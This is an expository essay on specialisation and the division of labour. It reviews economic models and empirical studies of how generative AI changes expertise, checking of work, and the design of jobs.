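Karl Marx quoted Smith's warning in *Capital Volume One* (1867) and argued that manufacture turns the worker into a "crippled monstrosity" by developing one skill at the expense of all others. He compared this to ranchers in South America killing a whole animal for its hide or fat. An independent craftsman uses knowledge, judgement and will, but in a divided workshop only the workshop as a whole needs them. Marx thought that the owner's capital gains what the workers lose. He therefore saw the damage as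 partly a loss of power, which a few years of school could not restore, and he mocked Smith's remedy as education in "homeopathic doses".

Marx also quoted Germain Garnier, Smith's French translator, who opposed the schools because he saw the split between manual and mental work as one more useful division of labour. But this objection holds only if schooling has no purpose except production, and Smith also wanted workers to be able to judge their government.

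### Combining ideas

Experts who do complicated work can also get stuck in habits. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) describes a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. He then gave them puzzles that had a much simpler solution. Nobody who had simply worked through the first five found it, while more than 60% of those he had warned to be careful did. A habit formed in a few minutes of practice was easy to break, but one formed over twenty years in a profession may be harder to break.

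Habit matters for invention because many new ideas are combinations of old ones. Economists call this *recombination*. *Recipes and Economic Growth* gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on recombination and compared inventors to plant breeders who cross existing varieties to get new ones.

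The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to think of new ideas than by our ability to work through so many of them and develop the good ones.

Breadth lets one person combine ideas from different fields, but it doesn't increase the number of pairs that person can form. Suppose that two fields contain 50 ideas each and that one person can learn 50 ideas. A specialist who learns one whole field can form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. A generalist who learns half of each field can form the same number, but 625 of those pairs join the two fields, and no specialist working alone can form any of them. Breadth is therefore an advantage if specialists have already tried most of the good pairs within their own fields,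 or if pairs across fields are better on average. But it may take deep knowledge to tell which pairs are worth developing.

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million research articles. They took every pair of works in each article's reference list and noted which two journals had published them. They then compared how often each pair of journals appeared together against how often it would have if citations had been shuffled at random. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* appeared with *Experientia* far more often than expected by chance, and with *Life Sciences* far less often.

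They described each paper by its median pair and by the pair at the tenth percentile, towards the unusual end. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years.

| Median pair | Pair at the unusual end | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | Rarer than chance | 9.11 |
| More conventional than in most papers | Not rarer than chance | 5.82 |
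| Less conventional than in most papers | Rarer than chance | 5.33 |
| Less conventional than in most papers | Not rarer than chance | 2.05 |

The most successful papers were very conventional overall but contained a few unusual combinations. The pattern held across most fields and decades. But it is only a correlation, and citations measure attention as much as quality. Citing a distant journal also does not prove that anyone who wrote the paper understood the cited work.

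Unusual combinations can come from teams of specialists as well as from generalists. Uzzi and colleagues found them in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of single-author papers. The larger teams' median pairs were just as conventional. This suggests that a group of specialists can supply both the depth and the unusual combination, as the makers of the microprocessor did. But somebody in the group has to notice that two specialists' ideas belong together.

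### Slow fields and fast fields

Research comparing specialists with generalists has had mixed results. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili suspected that which group does better depends on how fast a field is changing. They reasoned that specialists in a slow-moving field gradually run out of good ways to combine what they know, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. In a fast-moving field, they expected specialists to be better placed to understand and use the new ideas that keep arriving, and generalists to struggle to keep up.

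To test this, they used the release of Soviet mathematics after 1989, which sped up some subfields much more than others. They followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000, all of whom had published at least four papers before the collapse. They measured each person's breadth in the 1980s as

1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²),

where each s is the share of the person's papers in one of 33 subfields. Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0, and someone who split their papers equally between two scores 0.29. Teodoridis and colleagues called people who scored 0 specialists and the broadest tenth, who scored above 0.29, generalists.

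The table shows how specialists' output changed after 1989 compared with that of generalists in the same kind of subfield.

| Subfields | Number of papers | Papers weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Less affected by Soviet work (slow) | 8% lower | 22% lower |
| Most affected by Soviet work (fast) | 26% higher | 43% higher |

The figures for the fast subfields combine two of the study's estimates. For example, specialists' citation-weighted output in fast subfields rose by 83% relative to the change in slow ones, and 0.78 × 1.83 = 1.43.

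Much of the gap between specialists and generalists in fast subfields came from generalists falling behind. Generalists' citation-weighted output was 37% lower in fast subfields than in slow ones, while specialists' output was 16% higher. Generalists also had 33% fewer distinct collaborators in fast subfields than in slow ones. They may have fallen behind partly because colleagues preferred to work with specialists, and not only because their ideas were worse.

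The study's design is good. The two kinds of subfield showed no sign of diverging before 1989, and the results held when specialists were compared with equally productive generalists. They also held in Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians had moved, so competition from immigrants is unlikely to explain them. But everyone in the study was a pure mathematician, so even the generalists were narrow by most standards. The study also compares individual careers, so it does not show whether a fast-moving field would make more discoveries without generalists.

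Teodoridis and colleagues add that the Soviet work extended existing mathematics without overturning it. When a new theory replaces an old one, as Einstein's did in parts of physics, specialists in the old theory may lose their advantage or resist the change. So a field that usually moves too fast for generalists can still need outsiders when its theories are being replaced.

### What voters understand

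Researchers have a career reason to choose the right breadth, but voters have much less reason to, because one vote almost never decides an election. In *The Division of Understanding*, Bonomi (2026) mathematically models Smith's fear that specialised workers cannot judge their country's interests.

His example is a port. A customs specialist understands inspections, a transport specialist understands lorries and trains, and a coordinator knows enough about both to make them fit together. All workers have the same fixed stock of knowledge, which they divide among fields. When they vote, they have only the knowledge that their jobs gave them. Their understanding of a political issue is

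fit / burden.

For each field the issue involves, we divide the share of the voter's knowledge in that field by that field's share of the issue. The fit is the smallest of these ratios, so knowing a great deal about customs cannot make up for knowing nothing about transport. The burden is the extra effort of thinking about several fields at once. We assume it is 1 for one field and 1.5 for two.

| Voter | Inspection rule (customs only) | Port expansion (half customs, half transport) |
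|---|---|---|
| Customs specialist | 1 | 0 |
| Transport specialist | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinator (half of each) | 0.5 | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 |

The two specialists average 0.5 on the inspection rule, the same as the coordinator, but the coordinator does far better on the expansion. Bonomi proves that this pattern holds generally in his model. In the most productive organisations, workers with broader responsibilities understand single-field issues no better on average than workers with narrower responsibilities, but they understand cross-field issues at least as well, and usually better.

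Productive firms employ few people with the broadest knowledge, because those people's work takes more labour. With three equally important fields and burdens of 1, 1.5 and 2, 48% of workers know one field, 36% know two and 16% know all three. If an election is decided by an issue that requires knowledge of all three, only that 16% understand it at all, and each scores 1/2, so average understanding is 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08.

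Bonomi then adds two candidates who want to win and who find it costly to design good policies. Voters who understand an issue poorly choose almost at random, so candidates gain little by working hard to please them. The public services that people receive come out as

output × (average understanding)^ε,

where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the quality of policy responds to voters' understanding. If firms gave everyone knowledge of all three fields, average understanding would rise from 0.08 to 0.5, but output would fall by 37.5%. With an ε of 0.5, public services would improve by 56% in spite of the lower output. With an ε of 0.2, they would get 10% worse, and people would have lower incomes too. The case for broader jobs therefore depends heavily on ε, which would be very hard to measure.

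Bonomi's main result is that markets can make workers too specialised, because workers earn wages for what their knowledge produces but not for being better voters. The result depends on some important issues spanning several fields. If every issue belonged to a single field, specialisation would not harm democracy in the model.

The best remedy depends on what politicians are deciding. When everyone gains equally from good policy, Bonomi finds that giving more people system-wide jobs is generally the most efficient way to raise understanding. When politicians can also direct spending to particular groups, they favour the best-informed voters, who notice it most. It can then be better to teach specialists about other fields while leaving their jobs narrow, which is close to what Smith wanted from parish schools. Giving better-informed people more votes could make spending more unequal. Better-informed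 people might also refuse to share what they know, even if sharing took no effort, because their rivals would attract more of the money once they knew more.

In the model, the workers at the top of every efficient organisation know something about every field, in the proportions that production needs. Because fit depends only on proportions, people who divide their knowledge equally among 100 fields perfectly fit an issue that draws equally on all 100. Only the burden of combining the fields holds them back, and in production they would do the work correctly but very slowly. This assumes away the capacity claim, that some goods need more knowledge than one person can hold. Someone who knew a hundredth of each trade involved in a jet engine could not design one, however long they took.

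If nobody understands the whole, coordinators are not the well-informed voters Bonomi describes, and turning more specialists into coordinators would help less. Voters can also learn from schools, newspapers and friends, or rely on experts they have good reason to trust, as Hardwig thought people must.

The survey evidence gives the model modest support. In a Dutch survey, people did slightly better on family policy questions that were closer to their occupational knowledge. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness was associated with 1.63 percentage points more correct answers, against an average of 49%. In a European Central Bank survey, workers who supervised a team or helped with strategy scored 2.57 points higher on knowledge of inflation and the bank's role for each of these duties. When Bonomi compared the same people in years when their duties differed, the gap halved to 1.30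 points, so part of the original gap probably reflects who gets such jobs. This evidence doesn't show whether better-informed voters get better policies.

Bonomi also applies the model to AI. Voters understand more if AI takes over narrow tasks, because more of the remaining jobs involve coordination, and less if it takes over coordination. Firms will choose whichever saves more labour, even when the saving is tiny and the political harm is larger.

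### Is specialisation only a remedy for limited minds?

George (2026), in *The Scarcity Theory of Specialization*, argues that people specialise because individual minds are limited, and that specialisation is not part of what makes thinking good. In this account, specialisation saves mental effort, helps people coordinate, and certifies who knows what. George argues that AI removes only the need to save mental effort, and points to large general-purpose models as evidence that a system can become broader and deeper at the same time once memory and time are less scarce.

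George bases the theory on three kinds of evidence: how major discoveries recombine ideas, the drawbacks of deep expertise, and the wide outside interests of eminent scientists. The evidence on recombination only partly supports him. The papers that Uzzi and colleagues found most successful were overwhelmingly conventional, and teams produced unusual combinations more often than individuals did. The wide interests of eminent scientists are weak evidence, because energy, money or talent could explain both the interests and the eminence.

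Specialists did better in fast-moving subfields of mathematics, probably because generalists did not have time to keep up. This result fits George's theory better than it first appears to, because he blames this kind of scarcity. A mind that could absorb all 33 subfields as fast as they changed would presumably have beaten both groups.

Some evidence also supports his claim about AI. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, report that BloombergGPT, a model trained largely on financial text, did better on financial tasks than the general model GPT-3. OpenAI's next general model, GPT-4, then outperformed BloombergGPT on finance while remaining good at much else. However, Hasan and colleagues argue that tools that are simple for users create complicated work for others. A financial adviser at the bank Morgan Stanley gets a summary of a client meeting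 in seconds, but the summary depends on data systems, risk controls and an oversight group. On this view, AI saves the adviser mental effort partly by creating new specialisms elsewhere in the firm. The argument rests on a few company examples, which show that this can happen but not how often.

In *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine defend specialised AI systems for their value to industry and point to the pitfalls of general ones. Their argument is compatible with George's view that breadth and depth can grow together, because a general system may be able to do a job that a narrow one does more cheaply or reliably.

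George's list of functions leaves out Babbage's reason for dividing work, which is to avoid spending expensive hours on easy tasks. Even if every mind could hold all knowledge, skilled hours would still be scarce as long as some workers or machines cost more to use than others.

His claim about coordination also needs qualifying. Specialisms help people coordinate because people can tell from a job title whom to ask. But Becker and Murphy argued that the need for coordination is also the main drawback of specialising. If AI let one person cover several fields, there would be fewer specialists to coordinate, so specialisms would be less needed for coordination as well as for saving mental effort.

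Certification is more likely to last, especially in fields where people can't easily check an answer for themselves. Patients who get a diagnosis from a broad AI system still want to know whether to trust it, and at present they can ask a licensed doctor. People have less need for a specialist to vouch for a machine repair, because they can see whether the machine runs.

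## Can AI let one person do the work of several specialists?

One general-purpose AI model can draft a contract, debug a program and decipher a coded letter. By late 2026 such models were also good at much of the specialists' own work. AI is surpassing people in mathematics and computer programming, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an October AFP report in The Straits Times. In November the American economist Jason Furman described a program he had built that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. His *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) argues that AI can now write decent economics papers and very good briefings with almost no human help.

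Specialists become less necessary only if people outside a field can get such work out of a model and know that it is good.

### Outsiders and old ciphers

In 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 briefing on French and allied troop positions, meant for Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. Nobody had published a full reading of it in the intervening 217 years. Church gave the model a blurry copy from a 1969 French Army journal, and it transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), transcription and code-breaking are normally done by different specialists. Church told AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period.

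Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

The ciphers are weaker evidence that AI can replace expertise than they first appear. Church was an outsider to history, but he works with AI for a living. Older methods could also have solved his cipher, perhaps in a few weeks, but historians had more important things to do. "What AI mostly brings is persistence", he said. The field had also always been open to skilled amateurs, including Tomokiyo, who checked the solution.

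Ciphers also suit outsiders because a good solution is fairly easy to recognise. A wrong key applied to two dozen lines will nearly always produce nonsense, while the right one produces readable French about troop positions. A wrong key is more likely to produce something readable when the message is very short. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is little related material for AI to work from.

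### Consultants as data scientists

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a controlled experiment on people working outside their field. In March and April 2024, the researchers gave data-science problems to management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Of the 986 consultants originally sampled, 573 began the experiment and 487 finished it. More than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics.

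A random half of the consultants could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and had a short training session on it. The others had similar training on the websites programmers normally consult. Each consultant got two of three 90-minute tasks, which were cleaning data with code, finding faults in a statistical analysis, and building a model to predict football results. BCG and OpenAI staff designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would fail if a consultant simply passed them on to it. Forty-four of BCG's data scientists did the same work without AI, and their average score served as the benchmark.

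| Task | Consultants without ChatGPT | Consultants with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points below data scientists | 14 points below |
| Statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below |
| Prediction | 43 points below | 26 points below |

ChatGPT closed most of the gap between the consultants and the data scientists in coding, but less than half of it in prediction, where the consultants had to choose their own method. Consultants with the least coding experience gained most on the coding and statistics tasks. Those who could already code ended up closest to the data scientists, five points behind on both. The current version of the paper, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, concludes that the consultants as a whole did not perform as well as experts.

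Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better than the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI users learn nothing, because the comparison group had spent the same hours on the same problems using websites, so both groups may have learned a little. Three hours is also a short time to learn statistics.

Later research suggests that how much people learn with a language model depends on how they use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews two 2025 experiments in which people learned to program with or without one. On average the two groups learned equally well. But people who asked the model for solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more.

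The scores are out of date. GPT-4 needed a consultant's help at several steps, whereas a late-2026 model could almost certainly do the data cleaning alone. Consultants with today's tools would therefore score higher, but they would do less of the work and have less reason to learn how to do it.

### One person with AI or a team of two

The consultants worked alone, but most firms combine different kinds of knowledge by putting people in teams. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can replace a teammate from another department. Between May and July 2024 they ran one-day online workshops with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Some participants worked in research and development and the others in commercial jobs such as marketing.

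Each participant worked on a real problem from their own part of the business, either alone or with someone from the other department, and either with or without a GPT-4-based tool. Everyone had to come up with five ideas and develop one into a proposal. Experts who did not know which proposals had involved AI then marked them out of ten.

| Who wrote the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI | Chance of ranking in the top tenth |
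|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 standard deviations higher | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 higher | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 higher | 15.0% |

One person with AI therefore did at least as well on average as a team of two without it, with half the labour. The firm's executives had complained that it was hard even to find a time when both departments could meet, so AI also saved some of the work of coordinating. But a second person still seemed to help produce the very best proposals, since only teams with AI reached the top tenth clearly more often than people working alone without it.

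Experts also rated how technical each proposal was on a seven-point scale. Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Among people who rarely worked on new products, one person with AI did 0.32 standard deviations better than one person without it, while two people working together without AI did no better than one.

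It is harder to tell whether marketers with AI understood the technical side of their proposals. In many proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI almost word for word. Two people from different departments may have handed in similar proposals because the same model wrote most of both. That might be good enough for a first proposal, but somebody still has to turn the idea into a nappy that does not leak, and the experiment stopped well before that.

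### What people ask AI to do

Usage records show that people use AI for tasks outside their own fields. In *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI report, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work messages from American users of ChatGPT's business accounts. They used ChatGPT to match each message to a task in O*NET, the American database of occupations, and compared that task with the sender's job.

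Of the messages studied, 61.5% were about tasks common to many jobs, such as writing emails. Another 21.8% were about tasks from the sender's own occupation, and 16.8% were about tasks from another occupation. Excluding the general messages, 43.5% were about another occupation's tasks. That share was 77% for customer-service staff and 75% for designers.

People use AI for some kinds of work outside their own occupation much more than others. Engineering tasks, such as fixing software problems, made up 7.4% of messages from people in other occupations, while design tasks made up 1.7%. Among moderate ChatGPT users, those in workspaces with two to five accounts sent a larger share of messages about other people's jobs (18.9%) than those in workspaces with more than a hundred (16.3%). Perhaps people in small firms ask AI because they have no specialist at work to ask. This would fit Adam Smith's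 account of small markets, where the country carpenter had to do every kind of woodwork.

We cannot tell from these figures how much AI has changed work. Salespeople calculated prices and marketers wrote to customers long before ChatGPT, and both activities appear in OpenAI's list of tasks that commonly cross between occupations. TechInformed's *openai finds users venturing beyond their job roles with chatgpt* adds that the data record only what people asked for. They do not show whether anybody used the answer, whether it worked or whether an expert looked at it. The article also cites a Google study of Gemini, in which AI use was noticeable in only 21% of the typical occupation's tasks.

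What people ask AI to do is still a reasonable sign of what they are willing to try. Keynes imagines an economics columnist who builds her own website instead of hiring an engineer. This appeals partly because she no longer has to explain what she wants to someone else.

### A 35-person office

Furman, who ran the Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, has made a much bolder claim. He now thinks that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did. The council advises the American president, and its staff includes about ten senior economists, many on leave from universities, and about ten junior staff who often go on to doctorates.

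He bases this partly on his first job there, as a junior staffer under President Clinton. He tracked economic data, wrote short memos and helped to draft speeches. He believes AI could do 95% of that work if senior economists directed it. The other 5% was tasks such as finding a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz, then the council's chair, who had spilled something on his.

Furman thinks that whether AI can replace someone depends much more on what the job involves than on how clever or senior the person is. AI cannot brief the president, testify to Congress or argue with other departments for the chair, but it can write analysis and email it to someone, which is most of what many brilliant economists do. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, a neighbouring White House office, spend their time running meetings and building coalitions, so he thinks they are safer than some senior economists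 at his own office.

Furman knows the work better than almost anyone, but his figure is a judgement that nobody has tested. Part of the saving comes from doing the same analysis with fewer junior staff, which requires no extra breadth. The rest comes from having each remaining economist cover more subjects. Furman's council worked on Medicare payments, competition, criminal justice and power-station emissions, so ten people would have to cover a wide range. But they would all be economists, able to judge most of what the AI gave them much better than a marketer could judge a chemical formula.

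### Checking work one could not do

People who could not have done a piece of work themselves may be unable to tell whether AI has done it properly. BCG's own account of its trial, *gen ai increases productivity and expands capabilities* (BCG Henderson Institute, 2024), warns employers about this.

A machine repair done with AI's help is easy to check because anyone can test it, but a sales forecast or a contract clause is much harder to check because it may look fine for years before it fails.

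An example with invented numbers shows when an outsider with AI can do without a specialist. Suppose a specialist charges 400 for a job and makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases. An outsider with AI can do it for 40, but the AI makes a serious mistake in 10% of cases. A specialist can review the AI's work for 100 and catches nine out of ten mistakes. The table gives the average cost of a job, including the cost of uncaught mistakes.

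| Who does the job | If a mistake costs 5,000 | If a mistake costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 400 + 50 = 450 | 400 + 5 = 405 |
| Outsider with AI who catches no mistakes | 40 + 500 = 540 | 40 + 50 = 90 |
| Outsider with AI who catches half | 40 + 250 = 290 | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| Outsider with AI, then a specialist's review | 140 + 50 = 190 | 140 + 5 = 145 |

An outsider using AI can work alone when mistakes would have minor consequences, but when they would have serious ones, it is best to have a specialist review the work, which takes a quarter of the time that doing it would. Fewer specialists would then be needed, but each would serve more people, like the expert at the top of Garicano's knowledge hierarchy.

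Better models make fewer mistakes, so a specialist's review of their work is less valuable. If the review costs 100 and catches 90% of mistakes, and each mistake costs 5,000, an outsider who would catch none of them gains from paying for it only when the AI goes wrong in more than about 2.2% of cases (100 / (0.9 × 5,000)). But the outsider has to know how often the AI goes wrong, and people seem to be bad at judging this. GPT-4 could write a web page with an American flag that turned when clicked, yet it could not choose the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. After the BCG experiment, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the others that it could solve each of four problems that were beyond it.

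Staff at Procter & Gamble, by contrast, wrote better proposals with AI but were less likely to expect theirs to rank in the top tenth. Participants with AI also picked the best of their five ideas only about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for teams without it. Perhaps they had thought less about ideas that came from a model, or perhaps the model's feedback was too positive about all of them.

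Some of the usual ways of judging unfamiliar work are also becoming less useful. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. In the past, papers in more complex language tended to be better. Among papers written with AI's help, the relationship has reversed, so an editor can no longer take sophisticated prose as a sign of careful research.

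Asking a second model provides only a limited check, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A 2025 study described by Castellacci and colleagues found that errors in chemistry and physics had correlations above 0.8 across leading models from four companies. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. Both would be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors were independent, but on 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 8.2% if the correlation were 0.8. The correlation may be lower for newer models, but a second opinion from a human specialist is still more likely to be independent.

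People also fail to check things they easily could. An audit of 2.5 million medical and biological papers found one invented reference for every 2,828 papers in 2023, and one for every 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Checking whether a cited article exists takes a minute and no expertise. Such references are still rare, but the tenfold rise suggests that many researchers do not look closely at the papers they publish under their names.

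For other work, only a specialist can check the AI's output. An AI system that transcribes the medieval records of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris gets between 88% and 94% of characters right. If the errors fall at random, between 31% and 54% of six-letter words contain at least one. A historian who knows the notaries' abbreviations can correct many of these errors from context, but most people could not.

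Today's historians and economists learned to spot such errors by doing the routine work themselves. If AI takes over that work, firms and universities may have plenty of reviewers now but too few in twenty years. Castellacci and colleagues make this argument about doctoral students, who learn to write by writing and to program by fixing their own mistakes. They also give the standard reply that calculators did not end mathematical reasoning. That reply is weaker for language models, which can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

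### Does AI widen what scientists study?

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that applied AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

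Their teams were also smaller, averaging about 5.6 members rather than 6.9, and having fewer junior scientists accounted for two-thirds of the difference. Research teams have long been growing, which Jones attributed to the burden of knowledge. Smaller teams are the opposite of that trend, and are what we would expect if AI were doing some team members' work.

Successful scientists may have been quicker to take up AI, so Hao and colleagues compared people whose early careers had been similar. AI users still did better, which makes it more likely that AI helped, although the users may also have been more ambitious or had more money.

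Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then calculating how widely samples of papers were spread. The range was 4.63% narrower for AI papers than for other papers, and the scientists who followed up AI work engaged with one another 22% less. AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data. Topic popularity and funders' priorities explained little of the pattern.

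Hao and colleagues conclude that AI shrinks the range of topics that science as a whole studies, but their comparison does not quite show this. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole narrows only if researchers leave unusual topics to do AI work, rather than doing it in addition to their other work. Most of these papers used older methods, such as programs that learn to classify images, which need a lot of data on one subject. A language model that can help with almost any subject might have a different effect. Hao and colleagues' early results for the newest models look similar to those for older methods, while the 2026 study of article breadth found no clear change after 2022.

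*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to combine ideas in more novel ways and study newer things, especially when researchers adapt the AI to their field instead of using it ready-made. AI could still narrow research overall, because papers that are each novel can crowd into the same few areas.

The best evidence that AI widens the range of work a researcher can do comes from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Working out a protein's shape by experiment takes specialist skill, so many proteins had no known structure before AlphaFold predicted one. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures scientists already knew. They found no sign yet of a similar rise in drug development.

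AlphaFold predicts protein structures that biologists would once have needed a structural specialist to work out. Yet these specialists still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and they seem to use AlphaFold's predictions to help.

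## Will AI make jobs broader or narrower?

AI can make jobs broader or narrower. It can make them broader by reducing the skill and time each task takes, so that one person can take on more tasks. For example, a marketer who gets a usable chemical idea from a model may not need a researcher for a first proposal. AI can also make jobs narrower by making *hand-offs* quicker. A hand-off is the passing of unfinished work from one worker or system to another, and it takes time because the next person has to learn what the last one did and why. If AI writes an explanation of the earlier work, a firm can more easily split the work among more people. Becker and Murphy's trade-off between specialising and coordinating still applies, but AI affects both sides of it.

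### Steps and chains

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these effects. It models production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. A worker can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and the worker can check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, which the paper calls a *chain*, and the worker then checks only the last one.

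Their example is a data scientist who chooses a business question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist is still responsible for all five but only has to choose the question, check the report and present it. So a job can cover as many steps as before while the person in it does fewer tasks.

A chain saves checking time, but one failure anywhere spoils it. If the worker has to ask again until the whole chain succeeds, the average time is

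time for one check of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × q₃),

where each q is the chance that AI completes a step correctly.

In one of their examples, a worker needs 25 hours to do the first step by hand, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. AI succeeds at these steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking one attempt takes 25, 3.5 and 4 hours. If the firm chooses the faster method for each step separately, the worker does the first two by hand and AI does the third, which takes 25 + 6 + 4 / 0.9 = 35.4 hours. If AI does all three as a chain and the worker checks only the final result, the work takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 hours. Giving AI the second step saves time even though AI usually fails at it, because a human doing that step would break the chain.

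This result depends on the generous assumptions that the worker's check catches every mistake and that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. The chain above needs almost four attempts on average, but if AI fails at the second step because it lacks some fact about the firm, it will probably fail the next three times too.

The order of the steps also matters, because AI can only chain steps that are next to each other. In the February version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over background reading, slides and examples to AI in one block and check the result. A tutor does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions, so AI can chain much less of it.

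Improvements in AI may change jobs little for a while and then a great deal. Suppose a piece of work has two steps that take 6 and 8 hours by hand, and AI is much worse at the first. When AI succeeds at the second step 80% of the time, the firm uses it only for that step, and the work takes 11 hours. At 90%, the work takes 10.4 hours. At 99%, AI also succeeds at the first step about 90% of the time, so the firm can have AI do both steps in a row, and the work takes 4.5 hours. If firms reorganise in jumps like this, small changes in jobs up to 2026 are weak evidence about what will happen later.

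### One job or two?

A firm that can redraw its jobs also has to decide how many tasks to give each worker. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's hourly wage is proportional to the total skill that the job requires, so

cost of a job = total skill × (time on tasks + hand-off time).

Suppose a firm needs an analysis, which takes one hour and a skill level of 3, and then a report, which takes two hours and a skill level of 1. If hourly pay equals the total skill a job requires, one person doing both costs (3 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 12. Two people cost 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 if the hand-off takes no time. If the analyst needs three hours to explain the analysis to the writer, two people cost 3 × (1 + 3) + 1 × 2 = 14, and it is cheaper to combine the tasks into one job.

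The single worker is expensive because the firm pays for analytical skill during the two hours of writing and for writing skill during the hour of analysis. This idle skill costs 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the hand-off costs 3 × 3 = 9. The firm should split the job when the hand-off costs less than the idle skill. Babbage's reason for dividing work is to avoid paying for idle skill, whereas Becker and Murphy's is that people gain by learning fewer tasks.

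The table shows how different kinds of help from AI change the choice, starting from the three-hour hand-off.

| Case | One job | Two jobs | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, if the hand-off were free | 12 | 5 | Two jobs |
| Without AI, with a three-hour hand-off | 12 | 14 | One job |
| AI halves the time for both tasks | 6 | 11.5 | One job |
| AI cuts the hand-off to one hour | 12 | 8 | Two jobs |
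| AI halves the time for both tasks and the hand-off | 6 | 7 | One job |
| AI cuts the skill needed for the analysis from 3 to 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | Two jobs |

If AI speeds up tasks and hand-offs in the same proportion, all costs fall but the best way to divide work into jobs stays the same. Whether jobs become broader or narrower depends on which of the two AI speeds up more.

The last row is more surprising because the firm splits the job when AI makes the analysis easier. The analyst now earns so little per hour that three hours of explaining is cheap. If AI had made the report easier instead, the hand-off would still have cost 9 and the idle skill would have cost less, so keeping one job would still have been better. Making a task easier can lead to broader or narrower jobs, depending on whether the task comes before or after the hand-off.

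With more tasks, the best arrangement is often between one job that covers everything and a separate job for each task. Demirer and colleagues add a third task that needs a skill level of 2 and takes two hours, with a half-hour hand-off before it. Three tasks in a fixed order can be divided into jobs in four ways.

| Jobs | Cost with free hand-offs | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | 9 | 18.5 |
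| Tasks 1 and 2 together, task 3 separate | 16 | 18 |
| Task 1 separate, tasks 2 and 3 together | 15 | 24 |
| One job | 30 | 30 |

The firm keeps the first two tasks together because handing work between them is expensive, and splits off the third because handing it over is cheap.

Comparing every arrangement soon becomes impractical, because thirty tasks can be arranged in more than 500 million ways before the firm decides which steps to give to AI. But the cheapest way of doing the first ten steps does not depend on how the firm does the eleventh, so a computer can work it out once and reuse it. When jobs are fixed, this method finds the exact best set of chains. When the firm is also choosing jobs, the computer must keep track of how much skill and time the unfinished job already contains. It can then get as close to the best answer as the firm likes.

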